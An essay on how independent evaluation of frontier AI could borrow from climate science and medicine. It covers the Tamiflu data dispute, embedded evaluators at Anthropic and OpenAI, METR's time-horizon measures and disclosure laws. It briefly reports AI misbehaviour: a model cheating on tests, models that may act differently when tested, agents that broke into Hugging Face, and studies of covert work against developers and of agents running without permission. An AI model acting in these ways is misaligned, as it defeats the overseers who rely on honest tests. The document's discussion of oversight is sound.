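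The archive was useful in CMIP's sixth round, when several new models projected more than 5 °C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, well above earlier estimates. Researchers compared the archived simulations with measured temperatures and found that many of the hottest models had also overestimated the warming of recent decades. The IPCC's 2021 report therefore combined several lines of evidence instead of relying on the models' spread, and estimated the likely warming from a doubling at 2.5 to 4 °C.

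Outsiders can check a climate model by comparing its archived output with temperature records that the modelling groups do not control. This works because the model describes the climate, which anyone can measure. Archived test results for a language model are measurements of the model itself, so outsiders without access to the model have nothing independent to compare them with. An archive of those results would be more like temperature readings from a weather station that only its owner may visit.

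The archive would still be useful. If developers ran the same tests under the same conditions and published full transcripts, outsiders could rescore them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they could have decided for themselves what counted as cheating. But the archive would only cover questions that someone had already thought of. Someone in Kenya who wanted to know whether a model would help with a new mobile-money scam would have to test the model directly.

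Publishing an AI test can also make it less reliable. Climate science does not have this problem, because public access to the CMIP archive does not change the physics of the atmosphere. The UN AI Panel notes that AI models can memorise public solutions during training, which is why evaluators increasingly keep their test questions private. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, in which case even a complete archive would record only how they behave under test.

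Data sharing was also easier to establish in CMIP. Most climate modelling groups are public institutions whose scientists gain recognition when others use their output, so they needed coordination more than compulsion. Medicine is a closer precedent for AI, because the owner of the evidence has often had a commercial reason to withhold it.

### The Tamiflu trials

Tamiflu is the drug company Roche's brand of oseltamivir, a treatment for influenza. In the 2000s governments stockpiled it in case of a pandemic. Britain spent £424 million and the United States more than $1.3 billion. They bought it mainly because they believed it prevented pneumonia and kept people out of hospital, rather than because it slightly shortened the illness. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had accepted in 2006 that Tamiflu reduced complications.

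In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, Cochrane reviewers led by Tom Jefferson were updating their work when a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote to them. He pointed out that the finding on complications rested on a 2003 paper that pooled ten trials funded by Roche, only two of which had appeared in journals. The reviewers had trusted a summary of the other eight, which they could not read.

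The reviewers asked the paper's authors for the data, and the authors referred them to Roche. The company offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have required them to keep its existence secret, and they declined. In December 2009 they published an update that left out the eight unpublished trials and no longer endorsed the claim about complications. Roche then promised to make the full study reports available, but sent only parts of them.

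The next large batch came in 2011, when the European Medicines Agency gave the reviewers about 25,000 pages of the trial reports Roche had submitted to get permission to sell the drug. The reports were still incomplete because the agency did not hold every section. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, campaigned publicly for the rest. Roche agreed in 2013 to release the full reports, about four years after the first request.

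The new review, published in April 2014, covered 20 trials of Tamiflu. The drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and it made nausea and vomiting more common. The reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications, benefits that had been the main argument for the stockpiles. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had access to far more trial data than journal readers did, had never allowed Roche to claim that Tamiflu prevented serious complications.

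The disagreement continued even with full access. In 2015 another group, with funding from Roche, analysed individual patients' records and found that people with confirmed influenza who took the drug had fewer hospital admissions and fewer chest infections that needed antibiotics. Cochrane's reviewers had given more weight to results for everyone who took the drug, because doctors often treat people before knowing whether they have influenza. Scientists can reasonably disagree about which group of patients matters more, but by then both sides could examine the evidence.

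The Cochrane reviewers were in much the same position as someone assessing a frontier model. A company had summarised its own tests, outsiders had relied on the summary, and the company offered more information under terms that would have stopped the reviewers from explaining what they found. But the reviewers had an advantage because the trials were over and the evidence they needed was already in written reports. Many questions about AI can be answered only by running new tests on the model.

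### Registering trials and publishing their results

Medicine has rules meant to keep trial results from disappearing. Registration requires researchers to record a trial in a public database, along with the outcomes they intend to measure, before they enrol the first patient. Others can then notice if the results never appear or if the published outcome is not the planned one. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. A 2007 US law also required sponsors of many trials to post results on a government website, normally within a year of completion. Sponsors who do not comply can be fined more than $10,000 a day.

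Compliance has been patchy. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, writing in the *Lancet* in 2020, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law. Sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and 64% overall, and the government had not yet fined anyone. In the European Union, Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that sponsors had posted results for about half of the 7,274 trials whose results were due. Companies had done so for 68% of their trials, and universities and other non-commercial sponsors for 11%.

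The European figures show that companies are not always more secretive than universities. Large drug companies, unlike many universities, have staff for this kind of paperwork. They also have to keep dealing with the regulator to sell medicines, whereas a professor who has finished a trial may never need the regulator again.

The European Medicines Agency has a stronger rule for drugs that reach its approval process. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit in their applications. Companies may ask it to remove commercially confidential information, but the agency decides. Drug companies went to court to stop it from releasing reports on request, but in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a general presumption that such reports are confidential. Publication has still depended on the agency's resources. The agency suspended most publication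 in 2018 while moving from London to Amsterdam, made an exception for Covid-19 medicines, and began a phased restart in 2023.

All this depends on a regulator's power to withhold permission to sell. Because companies need that permission, the regulator already has the trial reports when somebody asks for publication. Jefferson's team had no power over Roche, but it could ask an agency that did. Where nobody needs a regulator's permission, even a legal duty to report may achieve little, judging by the American figures and the European universities.

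### What developers disclose

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in July 2026 that AI has no equivalent of the standardised independent testing that medicines and aircraft undergo. The law requires some disclosures, but according to the panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025. The team revised its questions in between, so some of the drop may come from stricter marking. IBM, which does not build frontier models, scored 95, while xAI scored 14. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the same index, gives OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquired training data. OpenAI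 had described its sources only in broad terms, as public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. The report covers o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 models that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

Governments can test some models before release, but mostly only when the developer agrees. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute. A ministerial answer of 3 December in *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026) describes the institute as continuing to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Both accounts can be true, since the institute could test most of these models and still miss an important one.

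### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026 some outside evaluators have had much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

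Anthropic gave independent researchers employee-level access and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The company gave up any veto over publication but kept the right to demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) quotes these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

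METR worked under a broader restriction when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

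METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave readers information they could not have learned from Anthropic alone, because it drew on a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the research speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

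The gap between 1.97 and two hardly matters as a measurement, but a reader of the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was in private. Someone who read only the published Tamiflu trials would have been overconfident in a similar way. In this case an outsider found the discrepancy within three months, though the public has to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, whose tasks and terms differ:

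| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, without payment |
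| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This partly solves the problem of the company scientist who knows that a paragraph is wrong but may not explain why, because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

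Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, works under tighter limits. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will examine at least one model that exists only inside the company, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may act on them, but it is part of the organisation under assessment.

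Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the terms may improve.

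Unlike outside evaluators of AI companies, bank examiners get their access by law, so a bank cannot choose them, limit what they see or send them home. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. OpenAI had not used that right to change any conclusions, but METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

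### Disclosure laws and models that companies keep to themselves

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the powers that medicines regulators have. Developers that put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also give the European Commission technical documentation if it asks. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, have the model withdrawn from the market. The Commission's enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

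A developer does not need the Commission's approval before selling a model. A medicines agency can withhold approval until a company hands over its evidence, but the Commission has to notice a problem and act on it. The public sees much less than the Commission, because the law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content but not their technical documentation.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for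 five years. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require approval before release, and readers cannot repeat the tests from a summary.

Rules that apply when a company sells a product work well for medicines because an unsold drug does little harm. Companies also need permission to test a drug on people before selling it. But a company can use an AI model internally for months to write code, run experiments or help train its successor before anyone outside can buy access to it. Apollo Research points out that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise at this stage. It gives the example of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught that problem because it arose much earlier in development.

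Developers' duties under the EU's AI Act begin mainly when they put a model on the market. The Act's preamble leaves room to exempt a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore keep its strongest model for its own research and have to give the Commission much less information than if it sold the model. California covers part of this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. These summaries are not public.

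Regular reporting on a company is a plausible substitute for a rule that applies only once a model is sold. METR has tried a voluntary version. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual models, on a schedule that did not depend on public releases. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission, using models and information that the participants supplied. A law could require the same assessment of every large developer, whether or not its models were for sale.

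### Security, trade secrets and vetted access

Developers have serious reasons to restrict access to their models and limit what they disclose. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy once it has leaked. A full report on how testers got round a safeguard may teach others to do it. Details of training methods can be very valuable to competitors. Sharing them can also raise a safety concern, since a company that learns to train models faster may leave itself less time to test them.

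Some of these objections apply to particular forms of access, and companies can meet them without refusing access altogether. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. Auditors can also work in secure rooms on the company's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already work in much this way, so the companies evidently consider the remaining risk tolerable for a few people they have approved.

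Deciding what those people may publish is harder. Drug companies made similar arguments about trade secrets, and regulators could often answer them by separating evidence about a drug from instructions for making it. A trial report describes how patients fared, and most of it is of little use to someone who wants to manufacture the drug. Some AI evidence can be separated just as easily. For example, a company could publish how often its model gave dangerous answers without publishing the answers. But the best evidence about how fast AI is improving AI research is likely to be the company's own training results, which its competitors would like to see.

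A trusted intermediary can help by reading the full evidence and publishing a judgement. Medicines agencies do this when they approve a drug using data the public has not seen. METR does something similar, but it is a small non-profit that depends on the companies' consent, and anyone who doubts its judgement has no second body to ask. Giving the unredacted evidence to a public authority would provide a second reader without revealing the evidence to competitors.

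In November 2026, a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne granted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this did not justify refusing a parliamentary committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

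Byrne's argument is good, because competitors would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential. However, a committee of politicians may be more likely to leak the report than a specialist agency with secure premises and technical staff, which would also be better able to judge the evidence. Unless a law let it demand the report, the agency would have to ask Anthropic for it, as the committee did. A medicines regulator, by contrast, can refuse to approve a drug until it receives the evidence.

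## A field that changes within months, and faster forms of review

An agency with the power to demand a developer's evidence would still need time to assess it, and the developer might replace the model before the agency had finished. The common claim that AI moves faster than climate science or medicine is true mainly of how quickly models gain capabilities. It is less true of how quickly researchers gather evidence about harm, reviewers assess and publish that evidence, and universities train new experts. Speeding up one of these four processes can leave the others as slow as before.

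### Four speeds

Frontier developers release new models several times a year. Evidence about harm often takes much longer, because the harm itself takes time to appear. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in a *Lancet* journal that doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres had become worse at finding bowel growths without AI after they got used to working with it, with their detection rate falling from 28% to 22%. The examinations took place in 2021 and 2022, more than three years before the finding was published.

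Effects on jobs take even longer to establish. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data that show almost no effect. Testing models more quickly would not resolve the disagreement, which may come from differences between the two countries' labour markets. Other evidence appears suddenly, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

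A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and a typical assessment by IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, takes about three. In medicine, a systematic review searches for every study on a question and judges them all by a method fixed in advance. Rohit Borah and colleagues found in 2017 that such reviews took 67 weeks on average from registration to publication. The UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report each publish a main report once a year.

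Training experts is the slowest of the four. A student who began a doctorate in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, probably finished around 2025. Much of what that student learned about particular models is now useless, but they can still use what they learned about designing a fair test. New experts therefore go out of date more slowly than the models they study, although no country can train them in time for next year's report.

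### How fast capabilities are growing

The most widely used measure of the growth in capabilities is what METR calls the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR tried to apply this measure to GPT-5.6 Sol. To find a model's horizon, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time they took. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's results on individual tasks can differ widely from it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

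The UN AI Panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months, but the figure depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. With the old ones, the doubling time since 2023 would have been 165 days.

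These numbers have become less certain as models have improved. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. The enlarged set came out at the end of January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR gives two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as success. At a doubling every four months, the gap between them equals about a year and a half of progress.

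The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the results.

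Forecasters have struggled to keep up. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, guessed that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, conceded that the forecast already looked much too conservative. Progress may have sped up since then. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in its study of Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

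Progress in ordinary work is harder to judge. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work often lacks the clear instructions and computer-checkable answers that METR's tasks have. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest measurements, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as continued exponential growth on some tasks and weaker performance on work that calls for judgement.

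### How stale a report could become

If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Over a year, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, with a seven-month doubling time, and 2^3, or 8, with a four-month one. The last column below uses METR's fastest estimate.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
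|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 1 year (AI reports) | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 3 years (IPBES) | 35 times | 512 times | 5,100 times |
| 6 years (IPCC) | 1,250 times | 262,000 times | 26 million times |

The bottom row shows only that a panel on the IPCC's timetable could publish a report describing models that had almost nothing in common with those in use when the report came out. It is not a forecast. A 12-hour horizon that grew 262,000-fold would correspond to a task that takes one person nearly 1,600 working years, and nobody could set such a task or time it.

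An eightfold increase in task length does not mean an eightfold increase in difficulty, let alone in danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A model may also cross a dangerous threshold through a small improvement, then improve a great deal more without adding much risk.

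The UN AI Panel wrote its first annual report in about three months. If it does the same each year, the newest evidence in each report will be about three months old at publication and fifteen months old just before the next report comes out. At the panel's doubling times of four to seven months, task lengths would by then have grown between 4 and 13 times. To keep that growth below a factor of two, the panel would have to update its capability figures within one doubling time, including the time it takes to write the update.

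### The UN AI Panel's first report after five months

The UN AI Panel published its report in July 2026 with benchmark scores up to about May. It listed a top score of 88% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the top score at 94% by September, so models had solved half of the remaining problems within a few months. The report's figure for GPQA Diamond, a science test at doctoral level, was already about 95%, so that test can show little further improvement in newer models.

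Some of the report's charts were out of date when it appeared. One shows METR's time horizons on a scale marked up to four hours, although METR had measured about 12 hours in February. Another shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks, on a scale marked up to 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives later scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR was testing in June. Epoch may have recalculated the index in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. But the chart seems to have become more outdated during the delay before publication than in the months after it.

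Little else in the report has become outdated this quickly. It found that most targets of deepfake pornography are women, that a few firms in a few countries build the leading models, and that evidence about AI's impacts comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. A reader in December can still rely on these findings, which suggests that a panel need not update every chapter as often as the one that changes fastest.

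### Living reviews and guidelines

Medicine faced the problem of outdated reviews before AI did. In 2007, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews and found that 23% needed updating within two years because of important new evidence. For 7% of the reviews, that evidence already existed when they were published.

In 2014 Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed "living" systematic reviews to keep reviews up to date. The reviewers fix the question and the method as usual, then repeat the search at short intervals, often monthly. They screen new studies, add those that qualify and publish a new version if the conclusion changes. This saves them from starting again every few years, but the work is continuous, so someone has to pay for staff for as long as the review is maintained. A living review makes sense only for questions that matter to a decision, remain uncertain and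 keep attracting new studies.

The World Health Organization (WHO) built a living guideline on drugs for Covid-19 in this way. In March 2020 it advised doctors not to give corticosteroids routinely. On 22 June the British RECOVERY trial released preliminary results for more than 6,000 patients. The steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators but did not help those who needed no oxygen. Researchers pooled these results with those of other trials, a panel that included clinicians and patients weighed the benefits and harms, and outside reviewers commented. The WHO published its new recommendation on 2 September, ten weeks after the trial's report.

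The WHO also had to withdraw advice. In September 2021 it recommended a pair of laboratory-made antibodies for some patients. A year later it advised strongly against them because laboratory tests indicated that they no longer worked well against the Omicron variant, although the original trials had been sound. A finding about an AI model can become outdated in the same way when the developer releases a successor. The WHO relied on quick laboratory tests instead of a new trial, and AI evaluators could similarly rerun a few key tests on each new model to see whether an older conclusion still holds.

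Working at this speed had drawbacks. The WHO considered treatments a few at a time, so doctors had no complete guide at the start. It sometimes relied on preliminary reports, and it changed its advice on the drug remdesivir as more trial results came in. Keeping the underlying review up to date also required a large team of trained reviewers who could start at once. McMaster University in Canada led that work, and few universities in poorer countries could have done the same.

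The guideline came out quickly largely because the trials produced results quickly. RECOVERY enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and had results by June. AI has no comparable supply of large independent studies. A living review that drew mainly on developers' system cards would reach readers sooner, but it would still rely on evidence selected by the companies.

### Annual climate indicators

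Climate scientists update a few important numbers without repeating the whole IPCC assessment. Since 2023, Piers Forster of the University of Leeds and colleagues have published *Indicators of Global Climate Change* every year. They add the latest year's measurements and use the methods of the IPCC's 2021 report to recalculate quantities such as the warming caused by humans. The paper goes through a journal's open peer review, and the figures for each calendar year appear around the following June.

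In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues estimated that the remaining budget was about 250 billion tonnes from the start of 2023 and 130 billion from the start of 2025. A government that used the IPCC's number until the next assessment would have greatly overestimated how much the world could still emit.

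The annual paper covers only quantities with an established method. It has about 60 authors, compared with the hundreds who write an IPCC report, and governments do not comment on it as a group or approve it. The team can skip much of that process because the IPCC has already put the method through it, so reviewers mainly have new data to check.

This kind of update suits AI capabilities better than a living review does. Someone who pools drug trials can assume that dexamethasone is the same substance in each, but an average of the results for five successive AI models would describe none of them. An indicator shows how the results change from one model to the next. METR's time horizons already form such a series, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model. However, no broad panel has agreed on the method. METR chooses its own tasks and skips some models for lack of staff,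 and its trend has shifted when the tasks changed. The UN AI Panel could decide which measures to use and how to report their uncertainty, then leave testing organisations to supply new numbers every few months. Someone would have to replace the tasks as models mastered them, and run both the old and new sets for a while to keep the series comparable.

Living reviews fit questions about harm better. A review of whether doctors lose skills when they use AI could add new studies for years without changing its question.

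### How the AI reports handle updates

The International AI Safety Report ran into this problem with its first full edition. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, which did much better than its predecessors on several hard tests. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about it to the report, which came out at the end of January 2025. One person can write such a note in a few days because nobody has to negotiate it, but it lacks the agreement of the hundred or so experts behind the rest of the text.

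The team then introduced short "Key Updates" between the annual editions. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards. The next full report followed in February 2026. The longest gap between publications was still more than eight months, longer than both of the UN panel's doubling times.

The UN AI Panel plans to revise its main report during the year and to produce thematic briefs "on pressing issues as they arise". The topics it mentions include the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. These are important, but none is among the fastest-changing parts of the field. Briefs on capabilities and safeguards would do more to keep the annual report from becoming outdated.

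The UN panel has already shown how quickly a broad group can write. Its members first met in March 2026, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and finished writing in about three months. The IPCC's two comment periods alone take at least 16 weeks. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, so it gave up much of the checking that catches authors' mistakes in an IPCC report. Its pace of nearly five online meetings a week is also easier for a member with a research staff than for one with a full teaching load and an unreliable connection.

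### Acting early or waiting

Faster review reduces what the UN AI Panel calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it. If they act early, they may burden a harmless technology or prepare for the wrong danger.

Review cannot remove the dilemma, because some evidence doesn't exist until the harm has happened. But governments can require stronger evidence for decisions that would do more harm if they were wrong. Requiring developers to report incidents costs little and is easy to repeal, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. Banning a type of model costs more and needs stronger evidence. Governments may also have reason to be cautious about allowing something that can't be undone, such as the release of a model's weights.

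A panel could state in advance which results would change its conclusions. Suppose it judged that current models gave amateurs little help in making biological weapons. It could add that it would reverse this judgement if amateurs with a model did much better than amateurs without one in a controlled trial. Governments could then prepare a response before the trial took place, and the panel could address the result in a short brief instead of waiting for its next annual report.

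### Objections to faster review

Some questions do not need fast review. In 1979 an American scientific committee estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. Monthly updates would not have helped. AI has slow questions too, such as who is liable when a system causes an accident or how a labour market absorbs displaced workers. If Naam is right about the gap between tests and ordinary work, some economic effects will also come more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. A panel can set a separate schedule for each question, so this objection applies only to speeding up every review.

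A harder complaint to answer is that fast review favours well-funded authors who write in English. Someone who must translate a draft, consult colleagues and answer in a second language needs more time than a native speaker with assistants, so a two-week comment period excludes people in practice. The UN AI Panel warns that the existing evidence already leans toward rich, English-speaking settings, and hurried authors will use whatever is easiest to find. Paying for translation and reviewers' time would help, as would a fixed calendar that lets people set aside time months ahead. Even then, a quick brief will probably draw on a narrower group than a full report, so its authors should list whom they consulted.

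Much AI research also appears first as preprints or company web pages, without peer review, and the UN panel's reference list contains plenty of both. Unreviewed work can mislead the reviews that include it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several reviews found that the drug ivermectin saved lives, partly because they included an Egyptian preprint that its host withdrew in July 2021 over serious doubts about its data. When Andrew Hill and colleagues removed suspect trials from their own review, the survival benefit disappeared. The WHO's panel had rated the evidence as very uncertain in March 2021 and advised using ivermectin only in trials.

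Waiting for journals would not have solved this. In May 2020 the *Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths, and the WHO paused part of a trial because of it. The paper's authors retracted it within two weeks, after outsiders questioned the database and the company that owned it refused auditors access. In both cases people found the problem by examining or asking for the underlying data. An AI panel could therefore accept preprints but give more weight to results that someone else has reproduced. Reproducing a result may take only days for open-weight models, but for closed models it depends on the access described in the previous section.

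### AI tools for reviewers

AI could speed up some of the reviewing. The UN AI Panel reports that AI assistance has cut the work of screening studies for relevance by roughly 60% in some settings. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues described a system that reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work they estimated would otherwise take about 12 person-years.

Climate assessment is an obvious use for machine-assisted review, because the three main volumes of the IPCC's sixth assessment cited about 66,000 papers. In 2021 Max Callaghan and colleagues trained a language model that found and classified about 100,000 studies of climate impacts. They then mapped the studies against changes in temperature and rainfall. Strong evidence of impacts that might be due to human activity was twice as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones. This kind of mapping can show which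 regions researchers have neglected, but they still have to carry out the missing studies themselves.

Reading is only part of the delay, however. If screening takes ten weeks of a year-long review, a 60% reduction saves six weeks. Faster screening would not shorten the IPCC's comment periods or the sessions in which governments argue over the summary. AI tools would therefore help a small group writing a thematic brief far more than a large panel that needs governments' agreement.

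Judging studies is also harder than finding them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now come out "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that none of the six models tested on the group's own tasks met the standard expected of an employee. A panel member has to decide whether a company's test supports its conclusion, which is closer to judging studies than to screening abstracts.

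AI risk panels also face a problem that the IPCC doesn't, because the companies they assess make the best tools for reviewing evidence. A panel that used Claude to summarise evidence about Anthropic would be relying on the company's own product to help assess it. This could damage trust even if the model didn't favour Anthropic. A panel could reduce the problem by running models from two competing developers, or an open-weight model on its own computers, and having people check a random sample of the studies each model rejected. It should also publish the instructions it gave the models, so that others can repeat the search.

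## Few countries with frontier developers, and what other countries can bargain with

A panel that used Claude to review evidence would depend on the US government as well as on Anthropic, because the government can order the company to cut off users abroad, as it did in June 2026. Most countries have no frontier developer of their own to regulate, so to find out what a model can do, or to keep using it, they have to persuade a foreign company, a foreign government or both.

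### Hosting, using, computing and harm

The government of a country where a frontier developer is based can demand documents from the developer, send inspectors or forbid a release. The government of a country where millions of people only use the developer's models has much less power. It can restrict the product at home, but it can't easily make a developer in San Francisco hand over test results.

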